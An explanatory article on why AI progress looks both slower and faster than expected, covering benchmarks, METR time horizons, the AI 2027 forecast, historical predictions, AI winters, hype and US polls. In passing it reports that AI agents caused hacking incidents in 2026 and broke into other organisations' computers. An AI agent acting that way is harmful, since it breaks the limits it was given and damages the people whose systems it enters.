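# Why AI progress looks both slower and faster than expected

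## What "slower than expected" and "faster than expected" compare

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for work people ordinarily do by thinking, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or writing a program. In the 2020s much of the field's money and attention has gone to general-purpose AI, meaning single systems that can attempt a very wide range of tasks, such as the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Some people find the progress of these systems disappointingly slow, others find it alarmingly fast, and quite a few have felt both in the same year.

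The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, found that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. Progress therefore looks fast to people who didn't expect olympiad-level mathematics until the 2030s and slow to people who expected a dependable assistant by now.

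*Capability* is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. *Deployment* is the use of AI systems in products, workplaces and services. *Perceived progress* is how far and how fast people believe AI has advanced, which may reflect capability, deployment, or only the last chatbot they tried. An *expectation* is a belief, held before the event, about what AI will do and by when.

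"Slower than expected" and "faster than expected" compare an outcome with someone's earlier expectation. Suppose that in 2018 one teacher expected software to write a passable school essay by 2020, and another expected it around 2040. When ChatGPT arrived in late 2022, the first teacher could correctly say it came two years later than expected, and the second that it came nearly two decades earlier. Someone who had no view on the date may still be astonished by ChatGPT, but can't say it came earlier than they expected.

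### How researchers measure capability

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. SWE-bench, for example, tests whether a system can fix real problems in popular open-source software. Because the tasks stay the same, scores from different years are comparable, but a system may also have seen the questions in its training data. *Beyond the AI hype*, a 2025 briefing from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, says this probably helped GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, get high marks on the bar exam. It adds that a good exam mark does not show that a system can practise law.

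A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. Outsiders cannot always tell which models are at the frontier, because companies keep some unreleased. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. An Anthropic employee and a customer talking about "the best AI" that autumn would have meant different systems.

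A *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and times them. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve for how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. If t is the human time, the fitted chance is 1 / (1 + e^(b·ln t − a)), where METR estimates a and b separately for each model. The 50% horizon is the t at which that chance equals one half, which is e^(a/b).

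GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had an even chance of completing tasks that take people about 2 hours 17 minutes. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so this does not mean that GPT-5 worked alone for two hours. Its chance of success also varied between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the figure is a poor guide to other work.

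*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the 50% horizon, found that the horizon of the best models has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR has also been running out of hard tasks, and in May 2026 it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

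Its newest update, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. The models did worse on those that call for judgement than on coding. For example, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

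### Whose forecast, and of what

In November 2026, two commentators compared actual progress with *AI 2027* and reached opposite conclusions. *AI 2027* is a 2025 forecast scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass people. TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), judged that progress was several months ahead of the scenario. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, judged that it had fallen far behind.

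TheZvi was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own capability index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to help from AI. Naam looked instead at research tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google had given to AI at work. By his calculation, AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, and the original scenario predicted tasks more than 100 times as long.

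The two verdicts are compatible because TheZvi's is about how steeply test scores climb at one company, while Naam's is about the length of ordinary research tasks that AI systems at two other companies can finish. Naam grants that part of his gap comes from the units, because METR counts the hours a generally skilled person would need, and an expert in the field may need as little as a tenth of that time. But a hundredfold overshoot divided by ten is still tenfold, so the scenario does look too fast on this measure.

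### Four combinations of capability and deployment

Capability and deployment can each move fast or slowly, which gives four combinations. The labels are rough, and sometimes the only evidence for "slow" is that capability or deployment was low at one date.

The capability and use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, are both growing fast inside the companies that build them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The median researcher's daily use of the agents reached $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September.

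The AI models available to people in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America are improving as quickly as anywhere, but deployment there is slow. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that adoption probably remained below 10% across much of these regions, compared with more than 50% in some countries.

The opposite pairing, slow capability with fast deployment, fits AI prose. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and chatbots mainly produce text. Yet in *AI #196*, a newsletter from late November 2026 that also reports a rush of mathematical proofs by AI, TheZvi calls AIs "remarkably bad" at writing. That is one critic's judgement of style, and other readers may be less critical.

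AI capability and adoption have both advanced slowly for physical chores. In a January note on the limits of its time-horizon measure, METR (2026) put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. That model dates from 2025, so a newer one may do better. Few kitchens have a robot that could attempt the task.

A programmer at OpenAI and a person waiting for a robot to do the housework can therefore form very different ideas of AI's progress without either being wrong.

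### "Fast", "faster than I expected" and "too fast"

"AI is moving fast" is a claim about a rate, and its truth doesn't depend on what the speaker used to believe. It needs a measure, and usually another period or technology to compare with. Evidence for it includes the doubling of time horizons and the finding by Bengio and colleagues that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer.

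Whether AI is moving "faster than I expected" depends on what the speaker expected as much as on AI's progress. Readers of METR's Anthropic study could accept the same estimate and differ widely in how much it surprised them. According to TheZvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. TheZvi had already revised his views and changed them only a little in response to the study.

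"AI is moving too fast" is a judgement about what is desirable, and it depends on one's view of the dangers, the benefits and how quickly safeguards are improving, as well as on AI's speed. After AI agents caused several hacking incidents in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown in frontier development. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, and that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. People on both sides could accept every figure METR has published. Someone could also consistently think that AI has moved more slowly than expected but still too fast, if they think safeguards have moved even more slowly. Polls that ask whether AI is advancing too fast therefore measure disapproval rather than surprise.

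In practice, people combine these claims. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*: "Unfortunately, it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". "After all" compares the new forecast with an earlier one, and "unfortunately" expresses a judgement about it. A reader might accept the comparison but reject the judgement, or vice versa.

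### Hype, honest error and fraud

*Hype* is a claim stated more strongly than the evidence at the time supports, so hype can come true. For example, if someone announced in 2015, without any particular evidence, that AI would reach olympiad gold within about ten years, that claim was hype even though it came true.

A forecasting error is honest if the forecast fits the evidence available at the time but turns out to be wrong. Naam considers the forecasts he criticises honest errors because the forecasters had no data on real work. Second Thoughts' 2023 essay *The AI Progress Paradox* gives the example of driverless cars, for which much of the evidence did not exist until the cars were on the road. Its author knew of nobody who had predicted that people would confuse the cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

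A claim is fraud only if the speaker knows it is false and hopes to gain by it. "AI washing", which CFG lists among the signs of a fad, means selling something as AI when it has little or no connection with the technology, and it can be either hype or fraud. A start-up is hyping if it calls a simple spreadsheet rule "intelligent", but lying if it tells investors that a model does the work its clerks do by hand.

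METR's Anthropic study is harder to judge because some people could see evidence that others could not. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Mother Jones quotes one sceptic who told readers that the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence. Outsiders cannot check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. But METR acknowledged the redactions and stressed how uncertain its own researchers and Anthropic's remained, which people hyping a result seldom do.

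A careless summary of the same study could still exaggerate the speed-up by presenting a self-assessment as METR's estimate, which was 1.9 times. Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, but that number comes from informal polls and interviews.

### A wall, or faster than ever?

In January 2025, the journalist Garrison Lovely contrasted the opposing impressions in *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, a post in his newsletter, Obsolete. Lovely (2025) answered the question for TIME readers in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*.

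People who thought AI progress had stalled pointed to OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who had suggested in November 2024 that making models bigger no longer brought proportional gains. The Information and Bloomberg had reported similar slowdowns at Google and Anthropic. Many users had reached the same view on their own because chatbots seemed hardly better than GPT-4 had been in March 2023 and still miscounted the letters in "strawberry".

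People who thought AI progress was accelerating pointed to test scores. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a "reasoning" model, which spends extra computation working through a problem before it answers. In about a year, the best score on the verified version of SWE-bench had risen from 4.4% to about 72%. The best score on a very hard mathematics benchmark had risen from 2% to 25% within months. On a set of PhD-level science questions, models had gone from barely better than chance in mid-2023 to better than human experts. New models were also arriving sooner. GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3, while o3 came about three and a half months after its predecessor.

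Much of this disagreement came from people talking about different things. Sutskever was talking about the return on one method, users about everyday chat, and Lovely about technical tests, on which he argued progress had become invisible to most people. They also had different expectations. Anyone waiting for another leap as big as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had not yet seen it, and Lovely conceded that one might never come. In June 2024 he had predicted that the next generation of models would disappoint, but after o3 he wrote that he thought he had been wrong. Part of his evidence for acceleration was a paper on materials scientists, which MIT later concluded should be withdrawn from public discourse, and TIME removed the reference.

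The prediction that models would soon hit a wall and stop improving has held up badly. The 50% time horizon of o3 was around 110 minutes, and little more than a year later METR was adding models to its chart with a warning that it could not reliably measure time horizons beyond 16 hours. Sutskever's narrower point about scale has held up better. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, but that larger initial training runs still help.

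## Predictions that came true late and predictions that came true early

Most dated predictions about AI have been more hopeful than the forecast that it was about to hit a wall. Some of the oldest are by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of AI's founders. In 1957 Simon gave a speech they had written together to a meeting of operations researchers, and they published it the following year. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints its four predictions for the next ten years. The first was that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. The others were that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, that a computer would write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative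 statements.

Simon and Newell's 1957 prediction that a computer would become world chess champion took forty years to come true instead of ten. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, with vastly more computing power than anyone had in 1957. Their prediction that a computer would prove an important new theorem was nearly as late. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, which had been open since the 1930s, although people had chosen the problem for it. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would be written as programs, which still hasn't happened. Their prediction that critics would value music written by a computer is hard to grade because they didn't say which critics, or how many.

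Simon never withdrew his four predictions. When the philosopher William Rapaport asked him for the source of the one about chess, he called all four "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon 1998). That is a fair defence if the point was to persuade a sceptical audience that machines could do such things at all, but it doesn't justify the explicit dates. Simon also admitted in the speech that the evidence was thin, since very few programs of this kind worked yet. One could tell the letter O from the letter A, and several others knew the rudiments of chess.

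### AI winters

Expectations kept rising through the 1960s. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, that Simon was predicting general-purpose superhuman intelligence within a decade in 1960. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

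In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI research. His 1973 report concluded that no part of the field had yet had the major impact its researchers had promised. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that chooses among ten options at each step has a hundred sequences to consider after two steps and ten billion after ten, so a method that works on a toy problem can be useless on a real one. The Council then withdrew its support for AI at most British universities. American military funding for AI also fell in the 1970s, partly because of disappointment and partly because Congress had told the Pentagon to fund only research with a clear military use.

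An *AI winter* is a period like this, when funding and interest decline after AI falls short of expectations. A second one followed the 1980s boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Haigh dates it to the 1990s and early 2000s and describes disappointment as the main theme of AI's history up to then. As a later example, he cites IBM, which lost billions trying to build a healthcare business on Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

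An AI winter is a fall in expectations and funding, and capability can keep growing through it. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in the middle of the second winter. The statistical methods behind today's systems also gained ground in those years, often under the name "machine learning" because the term "AI" had become embarrassing.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

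The ten years Hinton allowed for his prediction have now passed. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology, and the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic employed about 55% more radiologists than when he made it. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

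His remark contains a claim about capability and some career advice. The claim has held up much better, since software matched specialists at spotting some conditions within a few years. The advice followed from the claim only if reading images was nearly the whole job and hospitals didn't respond to faster reading by ordering more scans. Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures.

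### Go, mathematics and code

The board game Go has so many possible positions that the methods behind the chess computer Deep Blue didn't work on it. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed ten years in an interview with Wired, though he added that he didn't like making predictions. AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, about eight years earlier than Coulom had guessed.

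Later surprises are easier to measure because forecasters gave numbers in advance. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher whose group had produced a benchmark of competition mathematics problems called MATH, set up a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best score on four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports the first results. The best MATH score at the start was 6.9%, and the forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and a little over 50% for 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, about what they had predicted for three years later.

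Steinhardt considered whether his forecasters were simply bad at forecasting. The contest website limited how wide a range they could give, which may have made them look more confident than they were. But he had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast without that limit. The score of 50.3% was already around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026. Steinhardt had thought the contest's predictions for MATH were too aggressive, and one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because AI was so far from being able to do it.

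Results on the other three benchmarks were more mixed. AI did much better than predicted on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (about 68% against a predicted 57.1%), somewhat better on a video-recognition task, and somewhat worse at recognising pictures deliberately altered to fool it.

Forecasters were also too cautious in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in the topics and others were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across this question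 and three language-model benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

The most recent miss involved LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to predict the best score on the benchmark's hard problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

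The experts' forecast was too low, since the question will resolve at 33% or more, but a 15-problem test can't show that AI made four years of progress in a few weeks. According to a note under the institute's post, the hard subset had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the forecast of 14% corresponds to about two, so the experts missed by three problems. Earlier models had solved three between them, although no single model had solved more than one. The benchmark's problems also change every quarter, and a model may do worse on the next set.

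### Predictions that came partly true

In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, so by September 2025 at the latest, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. In October Google's parent company told investors that AI generated nearly half of its code, which engineers then reviewed. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The 90% forecast was wrong for Google at the deadline and appears to have been a little high even for Anthropic eight months later, but it was much closer than a forecast of little change would have been.

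AI's share of code is also a loose measure. If programmers still write 1,000 lines a week and AI adds 4,000 lines of extra tests, AI writes 80% of the code without replacing any human work. Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, and nobody measures the share for the whole industry.

*AI 2027*, the April 2025 scenario that commentators disagreed about in November 2026, is much less vague because it included numbers so that its predictions could be checked later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that measurable quantities moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace in 2025, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. The best SWE-bench Verified score was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion rather than $18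 billion.

The 65% depends on how one averages. It comes from averaging within each category first, because seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The grade for coding time horizons varies even more, because a graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace predicted by that graph, but 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the underlying model. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was more favorable overall and judged that the predictions for August 2025 had come true in September.

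The forecasts behind *AI 2027* also changed. According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the scenario's overall timeline was close to the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the team began writing. Kokotajlo later said that the team's forecasts were already later than 2027 when they published. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, citing a Guardian article, reports that by the turn of 2026 they expected fully autonomous programming in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that their forecasts had moved only slightly earlier.

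Then METR published its study of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from it that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than the scenario predicted. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They now think an AI able to replace a leading company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also now expects this sooner but puts the chance somewhat below 50%.

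The new verdict rests on one estimate, which is not enough to conclude that the scenario was right after all. METR would not be surprised if the true overall acceleration were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two more of METR's reasons for caution. The index METR used covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was. METR also thought the estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds progress up again.

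On Metaculus, a website that pools people's predictions, the forecast date for "weakly general AI" moved later even as models beat one benchmark after another. It was mostly 2026 or 2027 during 2023 and 2024, and in July 2026 it was August 2028. The question requires a single system to pass a version of the Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a limited amount of play. Models have long been able to do the mathematics, but the question can't be settled until one system can do all four and somebody tests it, which no company has much reason to do.

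### Do bounded tasks arrive early and broad claims late?

These cases suggest that AI reaches bounded goals, with a fixed task and a scoring rule, sooner than people expect, and broad goals, such as replacing a profession or matching human intelligence, later. Second Thoughts offers an explanation. People can't see the full extent of some problems until they have solved the first parts, so their forecasts for the whole problem are too optimistic. Cancer researchers, for example, found that drugs that worked for one patient failed for another. But particular tasks often turn out not to need general intelligence, so a machine may master them suddenly.

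Broad predictions can also come true late for a statistical reason. If a claim requires four abilities, and each has a 70% chance of arriving by a certain date, the chance that all four have arrived by then is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, if they are independent. The real figure is higher because the same research drives all four, but it can't exceed the chance of the least likely one. Someone impressed by three of the abilities can easily forget the fourth.

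The record only partly supports the idea that bounded tasks with measurable results are solved earlier than predicted. Chess is clearly bounded, but computers mastered it thirty years later than predicted. Progress on resistance to altered images was also slower than predicted, even though a benchmark measured it.

A survey by the AI Digest, which asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to forecast the end of that year, is a better test because it included both kinds of question. These are the main results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*:

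| Question | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% (later 72%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (later 24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
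| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technological advance as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They underestimated revenue most. Part of that error came from the survey, whose starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that a correct starting figure, combined with the threefold growth that the bolder forecasters expected, would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion, which is still far too low.

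AI progress on bounded tasks doesn't always beat expectations. The respondents to this survey followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The 2022 superforecasters expected much less from AI, and their benchmark forecasts were much further off. The tendency to underestimate progress on bounded tasks is strongest among people who started out sceptical.

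The pattern also varies by decade. Haigh notes that in the 2010s machine learning began to exceed expectations in one application after another, after half a century in which AI had mostly disappointed. A forecaster in 1960 who assumed that bounded tasks would be solved earlier than predicted would have done badly.

There is more evidence for the other half of the pattern, that broad claims come late. Simon's prediction of general intelligence within a decade and Hinton's advice about radiologists both proved wrong. But people also make broad claims to inspire or warn, so some of the lateness may come from who makes them. Many broad claims also have no agreed test. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the main predictions of an influential 2024 essay that expected human-level AI by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong (that freely available models would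 fall away), and the other four as open or too early to grade.

### Which predictions people remember

Simon and Newell's speech is famous because its prediction about chess was wrong. A correct prediction in 1957 that computers would be slow to learn chess wouldn't have made a good anecdote. Similarly, if a hundred people guess dates between 2005 and 2100 for a computer to beat the best Go players, journalists will later quote the guesses that were furthest off, and readers will think everyone expected it to take a century. Hut's remark is quoted more often than Coulom's, although Coulom wrote Go programs and Hut didn't.

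Tournaments avoid much of this because the organisers fix the questions first. The Forecasting Research Institute set 172 questions in 2022 and has reported on all 38 that have resolved. Its forecasters greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. The specialists' median forecast for 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The forecasters also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

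The four AI questions are still weaker evidence than they seem. All of them were about language models taking written tests, and one improvement in language models would raise all four scores, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones. Researchers also like to build benchmarks around tasks that current systems fail, which leaves more room for forecasts to be too low than too high. A forecast of 12.7%, for example, can be too high by at most 12.7 points but too low by as much as 87.3.

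Luck with dates also affects how accurate forecasts look. Google announced its 50.3% result on MATH on the day Steinhardt's contest closed for the year. If Google had announced it a day later, the result would not have counted for 2022, and the forecasters would have looked much better that year.

Checking predictions before they are due can also make them look too cautious. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) revisits its author's January predictions for AI that year. By March her forecast for time horizons already looked too low, and after news of AI proving many obscure theorems she reviewed the rest, five months before they were due. A midyear check can show that AI has already done something it was predicted not to do by December, but it can't show that AI will miss a December deadline. The check will therefore find more forecasts that were too cautious than too bold,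 whatever happens by the end of the year.

### Who gains from overstatement

Companies have the most obvious motive, because a dramatic forecast can attract customers, staff and money. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that Anthropic gave METR access while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors who already own part of a company gain when others become optimistic about it too. Academic researchers need grants, and Simon and Newell were arguing for a new line of research to the people who might take it up. Overpromising can also hurt other researchers, as the cuts after the Lighthill report fell on the whole field and not only on those who had promised too much.

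After those cuts, modest claims became safer. Haigh quotes a 1977 AI textbook that opened with the aims of making computers more useful and understanding the principles of intelligence. Companies went back to the name "AI" in the 2020s, and he thinks they did so because the public knew it from films and would find bold claims about it easier to believe.

Critics can exaggerate too. Haigh uses Lee Vinsel's word "critihype" for criticism that accepts a seller's inflated claims and turns them into a warning. His example is the 2023 statement by hundreds of machine-learning experts that AI could cause human extinction, which he thinks reinforced the belief that AI matters more than anything else. Self-interest doesn't explain every signature, since Hinton signed just after leaving Google, where he had more to gain by staying.

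The opposite message has an audience too. Gary Marcus, who called *AI 2027* a work of fiction, has written several books arguing that the industry promises too much. That isn't evidence that he is wrong, but sceptics sometimes claim more than their evidence supports, as Haigh did in his own column. He argued that the way language models choose each word makes it harder for them to produce new ideas, and he reported that ChatGPT failed six altered versions of a famous probability puzzle. The failures were real, but models have since proved theorems that nobody had proved before.

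If incentives explained most of the errors, companies' claims should usually exceed what outsiders find. Amodei's prediction of 90% fits this pattern. So does Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put at about 6% likely. But Anthropic estimated that its own research was moving at 1.7 times the earlier rate, while METR's estimate was higher, at 1.9 times, because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to disclose less. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, defended the redactions in METR's report partly on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive.

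When people have an incentive to make a claim, there is good reason to ask for their evidence, but we can't reliably infer from the incentive how wrong the claim is or in which direction.

### The hype cycle

Many people interpret all this using the *hype cycle*, a curve that the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995. It shows expectations of a new technology rising to a "peak of inflated expectations", falling into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbing gradually to a plateau, where the technology is in productive use. Each year Gartner's analysts place dozens of technologies along the curve.

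The evidence for Gartner's hype cycle is weak. In 2010 Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer of Stanford compared where Gartner had placed technologies on the curve in different years and found that many didn't move along it as the model implies. The Economist estimated in 2024 that only about a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence, from excitement to despondency to wide use, and that six in ten of the technologies that fall into the trough never recover.

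The curve is also very hard to refute. Its vertical axis has no agreed unit, and a technology may take two years or twenty to move along the curve. Whatever happens, an analyst can say that the trough has not arrived yet or has already passed. The first AI winter and the expert-systems boom do support the more modest idea that early excitement often overshoots.

A curve with a single hump fits AI especially poorly, since the field has had at least two troughs. Moods can also reverse much faster than the curve suggests. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls researching a piece on why people had again become pessimistic about fast AI progress, only for everything to change as he was finishing it. A chart that follows "AI" from one boom to the next also groups different technologies under one name. The expert systems that disappointed investors in the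 1980s followed hand-written rules, whereas the chatbots that excited them in the 2020s learn from enormous amounts of text.

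## What the public expects of AI and how well it predicts

Researchers, executives and professional forecasters made nearly all the AI predictions that people now quote. Most other people have never published a dated prediction about AI, so pollsters have to ask them what they expect, and their answers depend partly on what they think AI is.

### What people think of first

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, according to *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Another 8% named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, 7% named AI images and videos, and only 3% named search engines.

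Someone who thinks first of chatbots will probably judge AI's progress by whether chatbots have improved, and someone who thinks first of the Terminator is comparing real machines with a fictional one. But Pew recorded only each person's first answer, and a person who says "ChatGPT" may also know that banks use AI to catch fraud.

The share of Americans who told Pew they had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025 and 48% in 2026. The 2026 figure isn't quite comparable with the others because Pew dropped a short introduction from the question that year. People also rated their own awareness and weren't tested on what they knew. About half of adults didn't use chatbots at the time, so many of them must have got their idea of AI from other people or the news.

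### "Too quickly"

Pew also asked about the pace of AI progress. In *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow, while 16% weren't sure.

In late September the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 US adults a similar question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the US was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, according to the Associated Press story that Fortune ran as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). These three answers cover nearly everyone, so some people who would have told Pew they weren't sure probably chose "about right" or "too slow" here.

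The two polls were seven months apart. In between, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, but the share saying "too fast" differed by one percentage point. The wording and samples weren't identical, so this can't show that nobody changed their mind, but it suggests that recent events have little effect on people's answers.

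"Too quickly" is a judgement about what is desirable and includes no date or quantity that anyone could check later, so these figures don't measure how well the public predicts. The people the Associated Press interviewed had different worries. A truck driver in Minnesota feared that self-driving trucks would take his job, and a teacher in Utah was frustrated that the government wasn't regulating AI companies.

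In the September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. This difference also suggests that people are judging more than speed. Democrats may trust the current government less to manage AI.

An opinion can also be common without being strong, and hardly any Americans call technology the country's most important problem.

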